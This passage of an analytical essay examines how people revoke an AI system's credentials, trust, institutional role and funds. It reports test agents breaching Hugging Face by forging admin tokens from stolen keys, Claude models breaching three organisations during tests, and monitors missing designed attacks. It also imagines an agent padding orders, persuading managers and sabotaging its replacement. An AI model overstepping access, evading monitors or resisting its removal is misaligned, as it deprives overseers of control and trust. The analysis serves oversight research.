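| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new administrator account |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and the agents gained a good deal in that time. Once responders started, they moved quickly. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents were using to exchange messages.

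Cancelling an agent's tokens does not shut it out if it holds the key that signs them. On 19 July a second group of agents, running a different model, found the stolen key material where earlier agents had left it and made new administrator tokens for themselves. They could have made more whenever the defenders cancelled one, so the defenders had to replace the key. In any such system, this also invalidates the tokens of honest users.

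On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*). Access is easier to revoke than other holdings because a company can cancel a key without knowing who has it. Hugging Face cancelled those two without even knowing which company's model was behind the attack.

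OpenAI has since tried to make this decision faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a new rule for when an AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under this rule, the alert of 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, over two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI is making this claim in hindsight, and the monitor would also have to recognise future incidents.

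Anthropic tested its own monitor against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitor reliably caught only eight. The attacks were specially designed, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour, but an agent trying to keep its access would presumably choose methods that monitors miss. Axios also describes a Salesforce product that blocks the credentials of a chosen agent or of every agent on an account. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but someone must first decide to use it.

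### Anthropic's three months

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April.

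Anthropic took about three months to start looking for the breaches, although the evidence was in its records all along. Once it looked, it found everything it reported in roughly a day. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The delay probably had little to do with concealment, since each model had mistakenly assumed that it was still in a simulation. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches either.

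Suspending the tests stopped the models but didn't cancel any credentials they had obtained. Only the organisations could cancel credentials for their own systems, and Anthropic notified them on 27 July, three days after it had identified the last case. If the models had hidden copies of keys somewhere outside the tests, those keys could have kept working during that time. A developer's control over its agent is separate from a service's control over its credentials, and people may need to use both.

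### The freight agent's 40 credentials

In these cases, people spent most of the time noticing the misuse, deciding to act and finding out what the agents had. Cancelling the credentials was quick. The freight company can expect much the same. The table divides its agent's 40 credentials into invented groups.

| Credentials | Number | Who can cancel them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived keys to the company's own systems | 18 | The company's administrators | One test key is missing from the records |
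| Long-lived keys to outside services | 12 | Each service, at the company's request | Some may work for many minutes after deletion |
| Short-lived tokens | 6 | Nobody needs to, if renewals stop | They may work until they expire |
| Access passed on to other programs | 3 | The company, at each service | Someone has to remember the connections |
| Key that issues new keys | 1 | The company's administrators | The agent can replace the others until it is gone |

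The administrators should first cancel the key that issues new keys, then check whether the agent used it before it was cancelled. The short-lived tokens will expire within an hour. The other 34 credentials take about five minutes each to cancel, or just under three hours for one person. If the agent's own account covers most of them, disabling that account would be faster, but it might not affect a test key that the agent created under another name.

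As before, the accountants notice the misuse after 20 hours and a director takes 4 hours to decide. If the administrators then need 48 hours to find the missing test key by searching the logs of every system it might open, the whole response takes about 75 hours, and cancelling the credentials accounts for less than 4% of that. A complete list of credentials would save the company two days, compared with under an hour and a half for a button that worked twice as fast.

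The company could prepare for this by giving the system only the permissions that its task requires, as Stix and colleagues recommend, which would leave fewer credentials to find. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to record each credential when they create it, name a team that owns it and decide in advance who can cancel it. It also warns that a practice exercise that ends with an announced revocation doesn't count unless the team can carry the revocation out. These measures take staff time every month and bring no visible benefit until something goes wrong, which may be why so many organisations don't take them.

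Once its last key stops working, the agent can't place another order or open another customer file. It may still have a copy of whatever it read in two years of work. The company can change the passwords in that material and set new price limits before its next negotiations, but it can't take back the customer list.

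## Trust in the system

Trust is the readiness to act on a system's output without checking it. The freight company can cancel all 40 of its agent's credentials and still employ people who would approve the agent's next order without reading it. Trust differs from reliance, which means having no alternative to the system, and from authority, which means being entitled to decide. A depot manager who suspects the agent of padding its orders, but has no other way to buy tyres, relies on it without trusting it. A driver who refuels wherever the agent suggests trusts it, although it has no authority over drivers.

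Management can end the agent's authority with a memo. It can also reduce reliance on the agent, though lost skills make that slow. Trust is hard to revoke because each member of staff decides separately whether to believe the agent. If a director tells everyone to read the agent's orders, those who still trust it may open each one, glance at the total and click "approve". Han and Boyle would call that instruction operable but ineffective.

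The common ranking says that people withdraw trust slowly. A good deal of psychology suggests that they can lose it very quickly.

### How fast people lose trust

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, bad news changed people's trust far more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Both studies relied on people's reports of their own trust, and neither was about trust in machines.

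In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done, using eight facts about each. A statistical formula built from the same kind of data also made forecasts. Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the formula's forecasts alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the formula's would decide their bonus for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast close to the true result.

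People who had watched the formula work were less likely to bet on it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the formula averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the formula's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

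The other experiments, which brought the total to 2,367 participants, varied the task, the bonus and the human alternative. People still turned away from the formula when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and when the task was ranking US states by airline passengers, where human forecasts had nearly twice the formula's error. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both kinds of forecast, and 610 of them saw the formula do better. Even they tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

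Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. This can be reconciled with the betting experiments, because participants who had seen neither kind of forecast had more confidence in the formula than in themselves. Participants trusted the formula until they saw it make mistakes.

### Why trust can also last

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

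Trust can therefore protect itself. Someone who doesn't check a system rarely sees its mistakes, and so has little reason to start checking.

Ending trust in a source also does not take back the beliefs people acquired through it, just as revoking a key does not take back a database that someone has already copied. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the flammable materials to explain the fire. A depot manager who stops trusting the purchasing agent may likewise go on avoiding a supplier that the agent called unreliable a year ago.

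*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, that people's responses to news depended on both the kind of news and their initial trust in the industry.

People have even less basis for judging whether to trust recent AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), thousands of people talked with a partner, either an AI system or a human, that tried to persuade them. The researchers then checked the persuaders' factual claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims also contributed as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

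Trust may fall fast after a visible failure and slowly when the fault is hidden, disputed or known only to experts, which would explain most of these findings. In the betting experiments, people saw the true result after every forecast, and their confidence dropped within 15 forecasts. In the flight task, people could find the aid's errors only by looking elsewhere, and in the persuasion experiments they had nothing to check the claims against. The warehouse fire result fits less well, because readers kept the belief even after seeing a plain correction. The explanation therefore applies better to trust in a source than to beliefs people have already taken from it.

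Another possible explanation is that people keep trusting a system simply because checking it is tiresome. Participants in the betting experiments could abandon the formula with almost no effort, while a pilot who ignores an aid has to do more work. None of these experiments showed the same fault openly to one group and hid it from another, so they can't separate the two explanations.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

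OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows how users' feelings about a model can hinder revocation. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users protested at once. One angry Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, received 10,000 upvotes, and its writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again (Willison, 2025).

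OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o was more careful. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since built more of that warmth into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) puts that at about 800,000 people, assuming 800 million users. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because only paying users could. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o.

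OpenAI had the technical ability and the authority to switch the model off in August, and it did so in a day. Because customers objected, it then restored the model and kept it in ChatGPT until 190 days after the first removal.

Attachment is not quite the same as trust, and the protesters had other motives too. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27%) of 1,482 posts from the first protest (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). Other users had built their work around the model, and one called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and had another AI model sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28%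 mentioned the lack of an equal replacement, which is closer to reliance. Wu found the posts through the protest's hashtag, so these figures describe committed protesters and not ordinary users.

Users, not the model, organised the protest on X and Reddit. Users' attachment to a system can help it even if it plans nothing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models respond to vulnerable users, reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A misaligned system with such users would have people defending it from the start.

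OpenAI was replacing a product in August, and it might have refused to bring GPT-4o back if everyone had agreed that the model was dangerous, but people disagreed. Clubic reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over deaths, and that in several of these cases the people who died had discussed suicide with the model at length. Many users still stayed loyal, as one would expect when a fault is in dispute. The protest failed in February, after most people had moved to newer models and OpenAI had given two weeks' notice.

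Some supporters of GPT-4o are still campaigning. One of them proposed on 7 October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI can still switch off the versions it offers to developers, and it scheduled the oldest for closure on 23 October. If it published the weights, it could no longer withdraw the model.

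### Could a system defend the trust it holds?

GPT-4o's users defended it unprompted. A system might also argue for itself, and the best evidence of how persuasive it could be is a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI system or a human, and nobody told participants which. Random online workers acting as persuaders could win £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

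| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead in persuasion seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became only about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

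In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI raised about 21p more.

When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on new donations.

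These results are far from showing that an AI system could persuade people to drop an investigation into it. The researchers told the systems to persuade people about policy and charity, not about the systems' own conduct, and nobody argued the other side during the conversation. The freight company's managers would know that they were talking to the agent under suspicion, and their own budgets would be at stake, not £1. These differences should make persuasion harder. But the managers have had two years of good service from the agent, whereas the participants were talking to systems they didn't know. The agent could also talk to them every day, and no one yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

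An AI system could plausibly defend the trust people place in it, mainly by keeping them unsure whether it is at fault. A fluent reply to each accusation, even if it didn't convince everyone, might be enough to make a busy manager put off the question for another week.

### The managers who approve orders unread

Suppose 12 depot managers at the freight company each approve ten of the agent's orders a day without reading them. The company and the figures are invented.

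If the agent orders the wrong tyres and half the trucks stand idle, the managers will probably start reading its orders that same morning, without a director having to persuade them. They may overreact, as the people in the betting experiments did, and refuse to use an agent that still buys better than they would.

Suppose instead that the agent pads 1% of its orders, or roughly 300 in a year of 250 working days. The managers see only good work, because the tyres arrive on time and the trucks run. An outside auditor might notice the padding, but the managers would then have to weigh a stranger's report against the word of an agent they like, and the agent could answer every point in seconds.

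The company can expose the hidden fault by checking a random tenth of orders against a quote from another supplier, which would take about one hour a day. Reading every order properly, at five minutes each, would take the 12 managers a combined 10 hours a day. If the checker recognises padding on sight, the random checks would catch a padded order about every eight working days. The managers should see the results themselves, since seeing results changed people's minds in the experiments.

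Letting managers adjust the orders is a more doubtful remedy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. That helps a company whose staff unfairly reject a good system. But if the system is misaligned, a manager who trims each order by a tyre or two may feel in control and keep trusting the rest of the order.

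During an investigation, administrators can cut off the agent's access to the managers' inboxes. This will stop the agent from adding to the dispute, but it won't make anyone distrust the agent. Administrators can also set the ordering system to reject any order until a second person has entered an outside price. This works even if managers still trust the agent, so the company doesn't have to wait for twelve people to change their minds. Someone still has to decide to do it, and a director who trusts the agent may not.

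After a few months without a bad order, the second person may also start to trust the agent again and copy its price into the box, so the company needs to keep checking orders at random for as long as the agent places them.

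## Institutions that depend on the system

If the freight company's managers stopped trusting their purchasing agent, they would still have only two buyers to replace it. The simplest test of an organisation's dependence on a system is to switch the system off and see whether the work still meets an acceptable standard, such as Han and Boyle's service floor.

The length of the test matters too. A company with tyres in stock may not notice a day without purchasing, but may run short in the third week. Other organisations do worst on the first day, when nobody remembers the manual procedure, and do better once people start to improvise.

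### How dependence forms

Few organisations set out to become dependent. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to raise output keep delegating more. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) observes that institutions often give up responsibility through a series of local decisions that each seem reasonable. At the freight company, the agent first drafted orders for the buyers to approve. When two buyers retired, the managers saw no reason to replace them, and they later moved eight more buyers to other departments.

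Each of these steps makes it harder for an institution to stop using the system. Once staff have built their routines around one system, replacing it means rebuilding those routines. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how institutions keep control over technology they have adopted, leaving a cloud provider can require engineers to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets and replace the services that check users' identities. Staff also have to learn the new tools. Buyers who move to other jobs take their knowledge of suppliers with them, and those who stay get less practice. If an institution may use only certified products, it can't switch to a rival product until that product is certified too. A manual procedure that nobody has tried for two years may not work.

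Dependence can begin before the system arrives, when firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Students who expect agents to do all the purchasing by 2030 won't train as buyers, so there will be fewer buyers to hire if the agents perform poorly.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

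In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's model Claude under a public deadline, so we can measure how long the removal took. Claude had been cleared for classified work since late 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Many analysts used it through the Palantir-operated Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence.

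The removal followed a dispute over contract terms, not misbehavior by the system. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

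A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. It was harder to replace what people had built around the model. In March, Military Times reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

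Others were slow to stop using Claude. Some were still creating new workflows with it, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Their reasons were more practical than those of GPT-4o's users, but they too slowed the removal of a model they preferred.

In a memo, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed units to apply to keep Claude beyond the six months in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work with no viable alternative. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026), each application needed a plan to reduce the risks and approval from senior leaders. The memo gave priority to removing Claude from systems related to nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. A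 government contracts lawyer expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

The deadline passed in late August. On 10 September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the department told the BBC and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. The reason for the delay is unclear.

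The official account and the BBC's reporting don't fit together well. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier. The BBC's sources, who include former officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several also described Claude as embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be accurate if the remaining use was outside Maven. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made quick removal difficult, which is hard to reconcile with a move completed months before. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

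On either account, the department finished in well under the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. It hurried the process, and it had other suppliers available. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. The department has also signed contracts with Google and xAI. According to Michael, Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better".

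### Replacing one system, or doing without any

The Pentagon replaced one AI system with several others. A rich, determined institution with competing products to choose from can therefore end its dependence on a single system within months. The case doesn't show how long it would take the department to learn to work without any AI. Its return to Excel, which one official called wasteful, was the closest it came to doing so.

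Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department needs several. Having several suppliers helps if one falls behind or quarrels with its customer, but it may not help if their models share a fault. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If similar training had given every available model the same tendency to deceive its users, the Pentagon could not have escaped the problem by switching models.

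The Pentagon could also keep using Claude for months, in the middle of a war, because nobody thought Claude was working against it. If the model had been misaligned, those months would have counted towards the revocation time. The department would have had to choose between stopping at once and falling back on Excel, or relying on a system it knew to be dangerous. A misaligned system might also have obstructed the move, for example by introducing errors into the workflows it was helping staff transfer.

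A customer can also lose a system without choosing to. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion). Suppliers do sometimes withdraw their models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company. The proposed date is 12 November, which gives Cursor 76 days, less than half the time Hegseth gave the Pentagon. In early October that date was five weeks away, so it was not yet clear how difficult the change would be.

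### Do people lose the skill?

An institution that wants to do without AI needs people who can still do the work. The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the doctor had the tool. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

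The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After they had begun using it, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Scientific American, the researchers' explanation is that continuous exposure to such tools can leave doctors less motivated and less focused.

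The fall in detection may have other causes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with such long experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

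According to Healthcare in Europe, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they had the AI tool, still below the rate before it arrived. If they had only lost unaided skill, the tool should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But something else, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered the rates both with and without the tool.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable aid for spotting growths, they argue, give more attention to other parts of the examination, and this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the aid is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, described their work as hypothesis-generating.

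A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after its removal. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
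| Examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 (plus 1,739 with AI) |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI | While still using it for other patients | After its removal |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Rate without AI after exposure | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and may disappear once the tool is gone. That would be good news for anyone who wants to remove an AI system. But the experienced doctors had found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the Norwegian paper, also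 found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but it was similarly difficult to separate the tool's effect from that of time.

The evidence for lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study. Even if that study's result is taken at face value, the doctors could still do the work, at nearly four-fifths of their former detection rate.

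But all these doctors went on performing colonoscopies, and most had learned how before the tool arrived. The freight company's former buyers have stopped buying, and its next generation of managers will never have done it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that unaided performance holds up well until a person has delegated a certain amount, and then falls steeply. This theory has not yet been tested, but the paper specifies that a steady decline across all levels of delegation would refute it. If it is right, an organisation that finds its staff's skills intact in the first year could still see them fall steeply later.

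### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of dependence to whole societies. They argue that a passive loss of control, with no AI system seizing power, could become permanent. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately keep them that way through acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without people. A government can't entirely ignore citizens whose taxes and labour it depends on. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour.

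As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion. People who turn to politics to protect their economic position find that these economic changes have already altered politics. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, a loss Kulveit and colleagues consider "effectively irreversible". It could happen even if each AI system did what its designers intended.

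This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed people for important tasks, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

Any one firm could rehire its staff next month, but the argument is that a firm that did so alone would go out of business, so none of them will. An agreement or law binding all competitors could in principle remove this obstacle, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures to weaken the institutions that would have to pass the law.

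### The reversibility threshold

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to say when the loss becomes permanent. The reversibility threshold is the point beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take such large and lasting investment that institutions would rationally put the money into AI instead. A simple equation describes how they approach it. In slightly simplified notation:

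C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δ·D(t) − α·U(t))

- C(t) is human capacity in year t, meaning people's ability to contest and change what the AI systems recommend.
- D(t) is the share of decisions that people have delegated, from 0 to 1.
- δ (delta) is the yearly loss from full delegation, which Sahoo sets at 0.08.
- U(t) is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity, and 0 otherwise.
- α (alpha) is the yearly loss from disuse, which Sahoo sets at 0.09.

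An institution that delegates everything and never practises would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year and have about 39% left after five years. In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Measures such as public registers for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

These numbers are weak evidence. Sahoo based the loss rates on studies of other subjects, such as outsourcing in manufacturing. More importantly, the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise and the model can't show whether an institution could recover. The threshold is an additional assumption about what institutions would be willing to pay.

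The definition is still useful because it makes irreversibility depend on how much people are willing to give up to reverse their dependence. Past a certain point, a company may refuse to rebuild its purchasing team for the sake of long-term savings, but do it at once if its AI agent starts stealing. The Pentagon gave up a model that many of its staff considered the best available because its leaders had decided that something else mattered more. A society's threshold would likewise depend on how dangerous people believed the AI systems to be, and a misaligned system that hid its faults well could keep people from thinking it was very dangerous.

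### Keeping a way back

The reply to these arguments is that institutions can keep delegation reversible if they take care to. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition, that people retain decision rights and realistic replacements, allows a great deal of delegation. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* argues that a hospital or a court can adopt AI and preserve human capacity if it maintains that capacity as part of the system.

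Tran uses "retained option value" to mean an institution's practical scope for changing course after it has committed resources to a technology. The institution might switch to another provider, go back to a simpler process, or stop using AI and keep the underlying service running. An alternative is feasible only relative to a particular decision, with a stated standard of service, budget and time period. For example, a hospital that could replace its AI system within a year has no feasible alternative if it needs one tonight.

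Tran considers two invented hospitals. One has a committee that can order an AI system suspended, but no safe way to treat patients without it. The other could easily change systems, but nobody there is required to consider evidence that it should. Neither hospital can correct its mistake, and more money for a fallback would help only the first.

A right to terminate the contract, or a list of other vendors, is weak evidence that an institution can stop relying on the system. Tran gives more weight to a migration the institution has tested, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still have the expertise. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. *HAIF* adds a register of everything the organisation has delegated, and insists that people be able to take work back without stigma.

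All of this costs money, and the disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about whether organisations will pay. Both sides could be right about different organisations. A public hospital can keep spare staff if its government funds them, but a company with thin margins may find that its competitors have dismissed theirs. Nobody has yet tracked a group of organisations long enough to see how many keep their fallbacks working.

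### Two buyers and 120 orders a day

The freight company's agent places 120 orders a day. Suppose a practised buyer can place ten orders a day by hand, and the company can keep its trucks running for a few months on 60 a day by postponing everything except fuel and urgent repairs. The company then learns that its agent is misaligned because of a fault in the model's weights. The figures below are invented.

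| Option | Orders per day | Time to arrange | Does it remove the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two remaining buyers | 20 | None | Yes |
| A new agent built on the same model | 120 | 1 week | No |
| An agent built on a different model | 120 | 2 months | Only if the other model doesn't share it |
| Four former buyers come back to help | 60 | 1 month | Yes |
| A full team of twelve | 120 | 9 months | Yes |

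The quickest way to restore full service leaves the fault in place. Every option that might remove the fault keeps the company below 60 orders a day for at least a month, so a director who sees this table may decide to keep the agent running for now. Switching to the different model would restore the company's work but leave it as dependent on AI as before, which is roughly the position the Pentagon was in in October.

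The company could have avoided most of this by keeping six buyers instead of two. Six buyers could have placed the 60 essential orders from the first morning. At equal salaries, the four extra buyers would have used up 40% of what the company saved by cutting ten jobs. The buyers would also have needed practice, perhaps one day a month with the agent switched off. A single practice day with two buyers would show the company that 100 of the 120 orders would still be waiting in the evening, which it can't learn from its records.

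The company won't be able to call back its former buyers indefinitely either. In the first year, most of them still remember the suppliers and would return for a good wage. After five years, some will have retired, others will have settled into different work, and many of the suppliers will have changed. The company will then depend on the agent more than it does now, even if the agent has gained nothing.

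## Money

The freight company's agent can spend 2 million dollars from a bank account, and it holds digital tokens worth another 500,000. The bank balance is an entry in the bank's own records. When the agent asks to pay a supplier, the bank checks those records, much as a computer service checks a key, and refuses if it has frozen the account. Digital tokens are usually entries on a blockchain, a public ledger. Thousands of independent computers keep matching copies of it, and none of them can change an entry alone. The common ranking still counts both holdings as money and puts money among the holdings that people may never get back.

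### Freezing an account and recalling a payment

The company can tell its bank to ignore the agent, which makes any copies of the password the agent made useless.

Money that has already left the account is harder to recover. Settlement finality is the point at which a payment becomes unconditional and the sender loses the right to cancel it. Payment systems set this point so that recipients can safely spend the money or pass it on. A cardholder can often dispute a purchase for weeks, but a bank wire is usually final once the receiving bank accepts it. After that, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back, and it will get it if the money is still in the recipient's account and the receiving bank agrees to hold it.

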